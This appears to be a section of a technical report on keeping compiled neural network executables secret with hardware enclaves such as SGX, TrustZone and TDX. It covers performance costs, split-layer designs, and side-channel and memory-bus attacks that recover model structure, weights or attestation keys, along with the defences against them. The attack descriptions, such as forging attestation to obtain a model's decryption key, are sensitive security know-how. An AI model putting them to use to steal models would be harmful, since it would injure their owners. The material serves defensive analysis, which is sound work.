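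Intel's list of current processors with SGX contains only Xeon chips, which are mostly for servers:

| Family | Intended use | Most memory SGX can protect, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6 | Servers | 512 GB |
| Xeon Scalable, 3rd to 5th generation | Servers | 8 to 512 GB, depending on the model |
| Xeon D | Edge servers and connected equipment | 64 GB |
| Xeon E | Small servers | 0.5 GB |

The list leaves out some older chips, and many Core processors from before the change still support SGX. But a product designed around them cannot move to newer Core processors. In *eNNclave*, Schlögl and Böhme (2020) proposed using SGX to protect a face recognition network on a company's laptops. A company that buys laptops with Core processors today could not do this.

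SGX seems more likely to remain available on servers. Intel said several years ago that it had no plans to drop SGX from its Xeon Scalable processors, and the Xeon 6 chips launched in 2024 still have it.

SGX can therefore keep a binary secret in two main situations. In the first, the network runs on a rented cloud server, where the likely attacker is an intruder or a member of the provider's staff. In the second, the network's owner installs it on a customer's server, such as a hospital's, or on an edge server in a shop or factory. Decompilation is a realistic threat there because the customer has the file and controls the machine, as a phone's owner does.

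### TrustZone on phones and microcontrollers

Most phones have TrustZone, Arm's equivalent of SGX. It divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs Android and the apps, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The hardware prevents software in the normal world, including Android, from reading the secure world's memory. An attacker who controls only Android therefore can't record a network running in the secure world.

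TrustZone does not itself encrypt memory, although a chip maker can add encryption. Lee, Lin and colleagues point out in *Occlumency* (2019) that TrustZone does not protect against someone with physical access to the memory chips, which a phone's owner has. They add that TrustZone needs a trusted operating system, and a flaw in that extra code could expose the network. The phone's maker also decides what runs in TrustZone's secure world, so an ordinary app developer usually can't put a network there.

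Some recent Arm microcontrollers have a version of TrustZone, but the Cortex-M7 on the NXP board that Wu and colleagues attacked with DnD does not. The simplest protection for such a chip is to stop people from copying the program out. According to a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers described by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, secure boot and hardware locks on the chip's memory are light enough to be practical. Secure boot makes the chip run only approved programs, and a lock against reading would have stopped Wu and colleagues from using the debug port. The survey also lists attacks that extract a chip's memory or deliberately make the chip malfunction, so a determined attacker may still get the program.

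### Why small enclaves are slow

An enclave slows a network down through memory encryption, which usually adds little delay, and through paging, which adds much more. When an enclave needs more protected memory than is available, the processor encrypts some of the enclave's pages and moves them to ordinary memory, and has to decrypt and check them before the enclave can use them again.

A neural network is almost the worst case for paging, because every inference uses all the weights in the same order. By the time the program returns to the first layer, later layers have pushed that layer's weights out. Schlögl and Böhme put the cost at roughly 40,000 processor cycles for each 4-kilobyte page. For VGG16, with 138 million four-byte weights, that gives:

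```
size of the weights:  138 million × 4 bytes = 552 million bytes
pages:                552 million / 4,096   ≈ 135,000
cycles:               135,000 × 40,000      = 5.4 billion
time at 3 GHz:        5.4 / 3               = 1.8 seconds
```

This is a rough estimate, but it shows that paging alone could add more than a second to each image.

In 2019, Lee and colleagues moved Caffe, a deep learning framework, into an SGX enclave and ran eight image networks. Inference was 6.4 times slower than outside it. The processor reserved 128 megabytes of protected memory, about 90 of them usable, while VGG16 needed about a gigabyte for its weights and intermediate results.

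Lee and colleagues' own system, Occlumency, reduced the slowdown to 72%, but it would not prevent theft of the network. It protects the user's photographs and keeps the weights in ordinary memory, because its designers assumed the network was public. They expected the memory limit to rise only modestly, perhaps to 256 megabytes, but the largest is now 512 gigabytes, about 4,000 times the old limit.

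Old hardware still gives similar results. In *InferONNX* (2025), Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis used a Core i7-7700 with about 100 megabytes of usable protected memory. Their largest network, the 451-megabyte EfficientNet V2, ran 3.65 times slower in the enclave even when already loaded, and other large networks ran 2.15 to 2.38 times slower. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis attribute the slowdown to paging because the processor completed about as many instructions per cycle for the large networks as for the small ones.

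The networks were split into parts small enough to fit in protected memory. The enclave loads the parts from an encrypted disk file and runs them in turn. EfficientNet V2 needed 77 parts and ran about four times faster than when the whole network was loaded from disk for every request. Networks that already fit in protected memory gained almost no speed.

Compilation helps with small enclaves because it leaves out the interpreter. In Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis's system, the interpreter and its supporting software took up 59 of the 100 megabytes. A network's compiled code can be far smaller; it was 0.24 megabytes for ESM in Zhong and colleagues' tests. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis nevertheless chose an interpreter, partly because a user can't easily check that compiled code from a stranger won't leak private data.

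### The cost on current servers

With enough protected memory, the slowdown is small. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the language model Llama 2 in an SGX enclave on a fifth-generation Xeon. Intel lists a protected memory limit of 128 gigabytes for that chip, several times what the 7-billion-weight version needs. The enclave reduced speed by between 4.80% and 6.15%.

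| Test | Protected memory | Network | Slowdown in the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 128 MB | Eight image networks | 6.4 times |
| Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis | 128 MB | EfficientNet V2 | 3.65 times |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Up to 128 GB | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | About 5% to 6% |

The tests used different networks and software, so memory may not explain the whole difference. But memory clearly contributes, and much of the slowdown in the first two tests was attributed to paging. None of the three tests used a standalone compiled network, but such a program would read the same weights from the same encrypted memory, so its slowdown should be similar.

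The Xeon E's half-gigabyte limit is still slightly too small for VGG16's weights alone, though ResNet18's 47 megabytes fit easily. The 64 gigabytes on a Xeon D are enough for any of the networks in the decompilers' tests.

Very large models add further overhead. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, and data moving between two processors has to be encrypted as well. Intel's software for SGX also could not reliably keep data close to the processor using it. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis mention that newer versions of SGX with flexible memory protect only partly against physical attacks.

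### Graphics processors and confidential virtual machines

An SGX enclave can't use an ordinary graphics processor without exposing the network's weights. The graphics processor needs them unencrypted in its own memory, which is outside the enclave, so an administrator could copy them. A network that stays in the enclave has to run on the main processor, which is much slower for large networks.

In *SecureInfer* (2025), a language model split between SGX and a graphics processor took 2.06 times as long to run as the same model entirely on the graphics processor, and was 4.7 times faster than the model entirely in SGX. Running the whole model in SGX therefore took almost ten times as long as running it on the graphics processor alone.

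Newer data-centre hardware removes much of this limit. Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, instead of a single program. Intel offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and says most applications need no changes. But the owner has to trust much more software than with an enclave, since a flaw anywhere in the virtual machine's operating system could expose the network.

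Papers differ on how well TDX works with graphics processors. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) describes the support as incomplete, so models have to run on the main processor. But *EnclaveX* (2026) connects a TDX virtual machine to an Nvidia H200 that has its own protected mode. Nvidia did not yet support the direct encrypted link that would reduce the overhead of transfers, though this overhead matters less when the graphics processor has more work to do. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on the older H100.

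A cloud company can therefore protect even a large language model with modest overhead. Phones and microcontrollers lack this hardware, so models on them can't be protected this way.

### Putting only some layers in the enclave

If running the whole network in an enclave is too slow, its owner can put a few layers inside and run the rest outside. eNNclave starts with a public, pre-trained network and leaves its early layers, which detect general features such as edges and textures, unchanged outside the enclave. The owner trains only the last few layers on private data and runs them inside.

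Schlögl and Böhme tested this with a version of VGG16 that recognises indoor scenes:

| Layers in the enclave | Time for one image |
|---|---|
| None | 0.074 seconds |
| The last five | 1.313 seconds |
| All | 125 seconds |

Starting the enclave took 0.78 of the 1.313 seconds. A program that kept the enclave open would need about 0.53 seconds per image, or seven times the unprotected time. The 125 seconds are a poor measure of how much SGX itself slows a program, because Schlögl and Böhme wrote their own convolution code for the enclave without the usual optimisations.

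The split also lowers accuracy, because the owner can't adjust the public layers to the new task. On indoor scenes, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 57.1% with one set of public weights and from 62.9% to 60.1% with another. On a small text task, it fell from 48.5% to 47.0%.

### What an attacker gets from a split network

If the owner compiles the outer layers into an ordinary executable, DnD or BTD can recover their structure and weights. With eNNclave, anyone can already download those layers, so the attacker learns only which public network the owner started from.

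The enclave file reveals more, because eNNclave encrypts the weights of the hidden layers but not their code. In Schlögl and Böhme's sample, the code multiplies a row of 7,936 numbers by a 7,936 × 600 matrix, adds 600 numbers and applies a ReLU. The amount of data it loads confirms the sizes:

```
weights:  7,936 × 600 = 4,761,600
biases:                       600
total:                  4,762,200
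```

An analyst could read all of this from the compiled file and would be missing only the values. Schlögl and Böhme note that Intel's Protected Code Loader could hide the code but would make the enclave more vulnerable to some attacks.

The attacker can also see and change the data that enters the enclave. If the enclave hid a single layer and returned its full output, the attacker could recover the layer's weights with well-chosen queries, as happened when the small convolution was alone in an enclave. Hiding several layers together and returning only a label makes this much harder, but the attacker can still choose inputs that no photograph would produce.

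*TBNet* (2024) describes a more general attack, in which the attacker records what goes into and comes out of the hidden layers and trains substitutes for them. How well this kind of theft works depends on what the outer layers contain. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five ways of splitting a network:

| System | What it keeps in the protected area |
|---|---|
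| DarkneTZ | The last layer |
| Serdab | The first four layers |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights, and the ReLUs |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers |
| ShadowNet | The ReLUs |

SOTER and ShadowNet also disguise the weights they leave outside the protected area. The attacker in these tests could read everything outside that area and download public networks and data. It could also request labels, but the number of queries was less than 1% of the size of the training set. The attacker built a starting network from the exposed parts, then trained it on those labels.

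The stolen copies were poor when the whole network was hidden. They were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate when the network was split, and 4.24 times as accurate when it was unprotected. A thief could therefore make a copy from one of these split networks that was about 89% to 92% as accurate as a copy of an unprotected one.

This is because the owner in all five systems trains the whole network on private data before splitting it, so what the network has learned is spread through all the layers, including the exposed ones. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a split that was both safe and fast, and found that the best choice changed with the network and the data. An owner would have to search again for each product.

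These results don't show that eNNclave fails in the same way. Its outer layers are never trained on the private data, so they can't reveal what the owner's training added. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their tests because they considered its accuracy loss too large, although Schlögl and Böhme had measured losses of less than three percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues' system, TEESlice, also separates the public part of the network from the private part before training. It adds small private pieces to a public network, trains only those pieces, and removes as many as it can without losing accuracy. In their tests, the resulting network was as hard to steal as one kept entirely in the protected area, and about as accurate as an ordinary one. Decompiling the part outside the protected area would give an attacker only the public network.

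## What can still leak when the binary is secret

If the owner keeps the whole network in an enclave and sends its key only after attestation, an attacker has no readable file to decompile and cannot record the program's instructions. But an attacker who controls the operating system can still choose when the enclave runs, see which memory pages it uses and time it. Someone who can open the computer's case can also watch the encrypted data travel to the memory chips. Researchers have used all of these methods to learn about protected networks or to steal the keys that protect them.

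### Timing an enclave one instruction at a time

DNN Latency Sequencing, which Park and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, recovers a neural network's structure from an SGX enclave using only software. It builds on SGX-Step, a research tool that interrupts an enclave after every instruction. The attacker can't see the instruction or the registers, but can measure the instruction's latency, which is how long the enclave ran before it stopped.

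One latency reveals almost nothing, because most instructions take only a few processor cycles. But over a long series of instructions, different functions produce different patterns of latencies. Suppose an enclave runs the small network with Darknet, an open-source deep learning library. For the convolution, Darknet calls functions that fill the output with zeros, rearrange the input, multiply two matrices, add the biases and apply the ReLU. For the fully connected layer, it skips the rearranging step. The attack uses a neural network to label each latency with the function it probably came from, and the order of the functions gives the type of each layer. If the order contains errors and matches no known layer, the attack chooses the closest match.

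The attack finds the attributes by dividing each function into basic blocks, the nodes of its control-flow graph, and counting how often each one runs. When Darknet adds the biases of the fully connected layer, one block runs once for each score, so if it runs twice, there are two scores. A statistical model finds the most likely sequence of blocks, using each block's length, its typical latencies and the blocks that can follow it.

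The attack calculates a convolution's stride from the sizes it has found:

S = (In + 2P − K)/(Out − 1)

For the small convolution, this gives a stride of (3 + 0 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1. The formula requires the padding, but Park and colleagues calculate the padding from the stride, so their attack has the same ambiguity as NeuroDeX. They don't explain how they choose between the pairs of stride and padding that fit.

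Some interrupts arrive too late and let two instructions run, or too early and let none run. To reduce these errors, Park and colleagues averaged 50 recordings of each network they attacked. They aligned the recordings using the memory page the enclave was on at each step, which the operating system can see.

### How much of the structure it recovers

Park and colleagues tested the attack on Darknet, TensorFlow Lite and ONNX Runtime. For each library they used 300 randomly generated networks for training and 100 for testing.

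| Library | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy for one network | Number of filters | Filter size | Max-pooling size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% | 96% | 98% | 71% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% | 89% | 100% | 58% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% | 83% | 92% | 72% |

The 97.3% accuracy is the average share of a network's layer types and attributes that the attack got right, not the share of networks it recovered completely. The attack always found the right number of layers. Max pooling was difficult in Darknet because a single function performs it, whereas several functions reveal a convolution's attributes and can make up for one another's errors.

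The attack does not recover weights. Park and colleagues did not test whether it can identify which earlier layer a shortcut comes from, so their results do not show that it could recover the full topology of a ResNet.

The test networks were small, and larger ones would require much longer recordings. A recording of a Darknet network contained about 4 million latencies on average, while a single layer in Ngo's example for microcontrollers needs about 2 million multiplications. Park and colleagues ran the tests on a desktop Core i7, and Intel has since removed SGX from that product line. They argue that the method would work on other protected hardware because researchers have interrupted programs in the same way on AMD SEV, TrustZone and Intel TDX, but they did not test it there.

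One experiment tested whether knowing a network's structure helps an attacker fool it. The researchers built substitute networks with the recovered structures of two small image classifiers, LeNet and VGG-7, and used them to alter 500 pictures of clothing. The altered pictures fooled LeNet 57.8% of the time and VGG-7 83.4% of the time. Pictures altered using substitutes with other structures fooled LeNet at most 34.0% of the time and VGG-7 at most 46.3%.

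The attack matters mainly to owners who have designed a new network, not to those who use a published design.

### When the attacker has no copy of the code

DNN Latency Sequencing depends on the attacker having a copy of the library's binary. The attacker runs other networks through it to produce training recordings, uses its function names to label those recordings, and studies its loops to learn which repeat count corresponds to which attribute. This is realistic when a public library reads a secret model file. If the enclave instead runs a compiled network whose code is secret, the attacker has no copy to work from, so the attack as published cannot start.

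In their discussion of related work, Park and colleagues write that SGX can prevent attacks such as BTD and LibSteal because in an enclave "the executable can remain confidential". This is an inference, since they did not test a decompiler against an enclave or hide any code in their own experiments. Their source for the claim is SGX-Shield, a 2017 paper about randomising where an enclave's code is placed in memory.

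*On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments* (Puddu, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. It compares how well enclaves hide ordinary machine code and WebAssembly, a portable bytecode that another program interprets or translates as it runs. An attacker could recover most of the WebAssembly instructions, but machine code largely resisted even the most powerful side-channel attacks. An attacker is therefore unlikely to reconstruct a secret network executable from its timing and then decompile it.

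The attacker may only need to identify the operators, which takes much less information than recovering every instruction. TVM and Glow are public, so an attacker could compile known networks, run them in an enclave and train a classifier on the recorded latencies. The duplicates that Li and colleagues found in BTD's data suggest that different networks often contain identical operator functions, which should produce similar latencies.

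This would still be harder than attacking Darknet, where every convolution uses the same matrix function. A compiled network can have a separate function for each operator, arranged differently for each size, so the classifier would have to recognise many more patterns. None of these papers tests such an attack.

The operating system can also see which pages the enclave reads, whatever code the enclave runs. In the earlier example from BTD, a convolution's weights filled 18,432 bytes. If they began at the start of a 4,096-byte page, they would cover five pages, and the attacker would know that the convolution had between 4,097 and 5,120 weights. A list of such ranges, one for each operator, could be enough to identify a published design.

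Secret compiled code therefore hides a network's structure better than a public interpreter does, even though an interpreter is simpler to protect from decompilation.

### Leaks that reach the weights

Other attacks recover weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses a controlled channel, in which the operating system tracks which memory pages the enclave uses. Some activation functions read different parts of memory for different inputs, so the pages used reveal something about the function's input.

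A simplified example shows how this can expose a weight. Suppose an activation follows the small convolution and uses a different memory page whenever its input is above 20. The attacker sends images that are zero except for one cell and gradually raises that cell's value. The page changes when the value passes 20 if the cell is multiplied by a weight of 1, or when it passes 5 if the weight is 4. Dividing 20 by the value at which the page changes gives the weight.

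A ReLU compiled to a maximum instruction, as in Glow's code, does not have this problem, but an exponential may if the compiled network calls a standard mathematical library to compute it. Spielman and colleagues found functions with this kind of leak throughout popular machine learning frameworks, including some in the mathematical libraries those frameworks use. Keeping the network's own code secret would not hide a flaw in a public library it calls.

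In 2023, Zhang, Ding and Fei recovered weights from SGX using the processor's built-in power meter, which software can read. According to Park and colleagues, the attack works only on networks with ReLUs and requires the attacker to know the network's structure already. The attacker must therefore get the structure from another leak or a published design. Intel has since released updates that make the power readings less precise when SGX is on.

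Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, assume much less about the network. Their target is AMD SEV, which protects whole virtual machines. SEV encrypts memory deterministically, which means that the same value written to the same address always produces the same encrypted data. If v is the value, m is a mask calculated from the address and P is the encryption function, the encrypted data is:

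c = P(v XOR m) XOR m

An attacker who can see c can therefore tell when a write leaves a value unchanged. Suppose the middle cell of the small convolution's input is 0 instead of 5. The running total for the first output cell goes from 1 to 5 to 17 and stays at 17, so the last write does not change the encrypted data. The attacker cannot read the 17 but learns that the last product was zero.

HyperTheft records these repeats during a run and gives them to a neural network, which generates weights for a new network that does the same task. The attacker needs to know only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and the type of task. For a task with two possible answers, one run is enough. With more answers, HyperTheft makes a separate yes-or-no network for each and needs at least as many runs as there are answers.

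Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, with accuracies of 77% to 97% on test data. These weights are working substitutes for the owner's, not exact copies. The tests included executables compiled with Glow, so compiling a network does not prevent the attack. The attacker also does not need to know the network's structure, which makes this attack a more serious threat to a secret network executable than DNN Latency Sequencing.

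HyperTheft has not been shown to work on SGX. Even software with administrator rights cannot read SGX's encrypted memory, so the attacker would have to connect equipment to the machine.

### Watching the memory bus

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues watched the traffic between a processor and its memory using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the computer. The data was encrypted but the addresses were not, so they could see which parts of memory an enclave used, though only when the processor's cache did not already hold the data. Such equipment reportedly cost about $170,000.

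In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three much cheaper attacks on Intel's server processors:

| Attack | Processors affected | Cost of equipment | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 3rd-generation Xeon | Under $1,000 | Encrypted data, from which the attacker can extract an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 3rd-generation Xeon | Under €50 | The decrypted contents of enclave memory |
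| TEE.fail | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | Under $1,000 | Encrypted data, from which the attacker can extract attestation and other keys |

Battering RAM is the most direct threat to a secret binary. Its interposer redirects memory requests so that the attacker can read and write protected memory. An attacker could wait until the enclave had decrypted the network, copy the code and weights, and run them through a decompiler. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says it leaves no trace. The published interposer works only with DDR4 memory, but SecurityWeek reports that the researchers think a more advanced one might work with its successor, DDR5.

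WireTap and TEE.fail only observe encrypted data. Both rely on deterministic encryption, which server versions of SGX use. The attacker builds a dictionary that matches known values to their encrypted forms, then uses it to identify what the enclave reads later. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that attackers can build the WireTap device from second-hand electronics.

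This works when there are few possible values. For example, a program making a digital signature may process a secret number a few bits at a time and read one table entry for each group. With four-bit groups, the table has only 16 entries, so the attacker can recognise the right one. Weights are much harder to read this way because the encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes. The small convolution's four weights would fill one block, and they have far too many possible combinations for a dictionary.

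Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel switched to deterministic encryption on servers so that SGX could protect more memory. Earlier SGX chips encrypted the same value differently each time but could protect at most 512 megabytes, while the newer ones can protect up to a terabyte. This change made enclaves practical for large networks, but it also made these attacks possible. Park and colleagues write that single-socket servers still use the older kind of encryption. These probably include the Xeon E, which has enough protected memory for a network the size of ResNet18.

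Combining TEE.fail's equipment with HyperTheft might expose a network's weights on SGX, but nobody has demonstrated this. The equipment can monitor only one memory channel, and a server with DDR5 needs at least 16 channels to use SGX. It also misses any data that stays in the processor's cache. HyperTheft was designed to use a record of the whole run, but the equipment would capture only a small part of it.

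### What an attacker can do with a stolen attestation key

An attacker can get the network without reading it from memory by tricking the owner's server into sending the key that decrypts it. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that Intel certifies for each machine and used it to approve attestation keys of their own. They could then sign a report for any program on any processor, without using an enclave.

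With such a key, an attacker could obtain the secret binary. The attacker would run an imitation of the owner's loader on an ordinary computer and agree on a session key with the owner's server. The attacker would then forge a report that contains the real loader's measurement, which is easy to calculate because the loader is readable, and marks the enclave as being in production mode. The server's check for security updates would also succeed, because Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a fully updated machine. The server would then send the network's key, and the attacker could decrypt the network and run DnD or BTD on it.

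None of the three attacks was tested on a compiled network, but Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the main steps on other software. They extracted configuration secrets from BuilderNet, a system that processes Ethereum transactions inside Intel TDX. They also ran unprotected language-model software that still passed the attestation check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors. Finally, they took a private key directly from the enclave of a blockchain system called Secret, without using the machine's attestation key. A loader's session key might be vulnerable in the same way, so better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not be enough.

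Intel (2025) considers interposer attacks outside the scope of what SGX protects against, and did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It repeated this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, and AMD takes the same position on its own processors in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel had described the limits of its memory encryption in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021), where it recommended a stronger method, with counters and an integrity check, for traffic between processors.

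Intel advises anyone who relies on SGX to consider who has physical control of the machine. Certificates let a platform's owner identify its machines during attestation, so the network's owner can send the key only to machines on an approved list. This would stop an attacker from using a key stolen from a machine that isn't on the list.

The list works well for a network in a cloud data centre if the network's owner trusts the provider to keep attackers away from the hardware, but many owners use an enclave so that they don't have to trust the provider. The list is much less useful for a network installed on a customer's own server, because that server has to be on the list and the customer has physical access to it.

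An attacker does not always need physical access to steal an attestation secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* describes a software-only attack that extracted one from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. This attack does not apply to Intel's chips, but SGX has had similar failures. In 2018, for example, the Foreshadow attack extracted SGX keys through a flaw in how the processor executes instructions ahead of time. Intel can fix some of these flaws with updates, so the owner's server should check during attestation that the updates are installed.

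### Which defence stops which leak

Each defence works against only some of these leaks:

| Leak | What the attacker gets | Defence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency of each instruction | Structure | Interrupt notification | Does not stop all interrupt counting |
| Page use in activation functions | Weights | Functions that use memory in the same way for every input | Developers have to check every library routine |
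| Power readings | Weights, if the structure is known | Processor updates | The machine must have them installed |
| Repeated encrypted data | A working substitute | Hiding encrypted memory from software | Does not stop an interposer |
| Redirected memory requests | Code and weights | Memory encryption with an integrity check | Available only on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 |
| Dictionary of encrypted values | Attestation and other keys | Checking who controls the machine | Does not stop a customer who owns the machine |

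Park and colleagues recommend AEX-Notify, Intel's interrupt notification, as a defence against their attack. After an interrupt, the enclave first runs a short routine that loads the code and data for its next instruction into the processor's cache. The instruction then finishes so quickly that the attacker can't reliably interrupt the enclave right after it. The routine also adds a random delay to hide whether an interrupt arrived during the routine or during the program.

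Park and colleagues expect this to work but did not test it. The enclave's developer has to turn it on, and the processor has to support it. Intel's development kit has included the routine since version 2.22, but most other popular tools for building enclaves, including Gramine and Open Enclave, did not support it when Park and colleagues checked.

Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) found in *AEX-NStep* that AEX-Notify does not stop every attack that counts interrupts. They used hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core, and measured how much the enclave slowed down their own program. This let them identify and ignore the interrupts that had landed in the protective routine. In one test, they interrupted the enclave after exactly one instruction 45% of the time. They also extracted a signing key from an enclave protected by AEX-Notify.

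One of Dutly and colleagues' methods averages many runs, so it suits secrets that stay the same from run to run, such as a network's structure. But DNN Latency Sequencing needs the latency of each instruction, and an approximate count contains much less information. Dutly and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the vulnerable code or has a copy of the enclave. Combining AEX-Notify with secret code should therefore make the structure considerably harder to recover than either would alone, although nobody has measured by how much.

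Cryptographic software often avoids timing leaks by following the same steps whatever the secret is. This does little to hide a network's structure, because a large convolution does more work than a small one even if neither contains a revealing branch. To hide the difference, the program would have to add useless work until all its operators looked alike, which would make it much slower. The owner could instead replace the design with one that gives the same results, but the attacker would recover a design that works just as well.

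The same approach is much more practical for protecting weights. Making an activation function do the same work for every input adds little computation, because the function is only a small part of the network's total. Spielman and colleagues recommend checking machine learning code for side channels as strictly as developers check cryptographic libraries.
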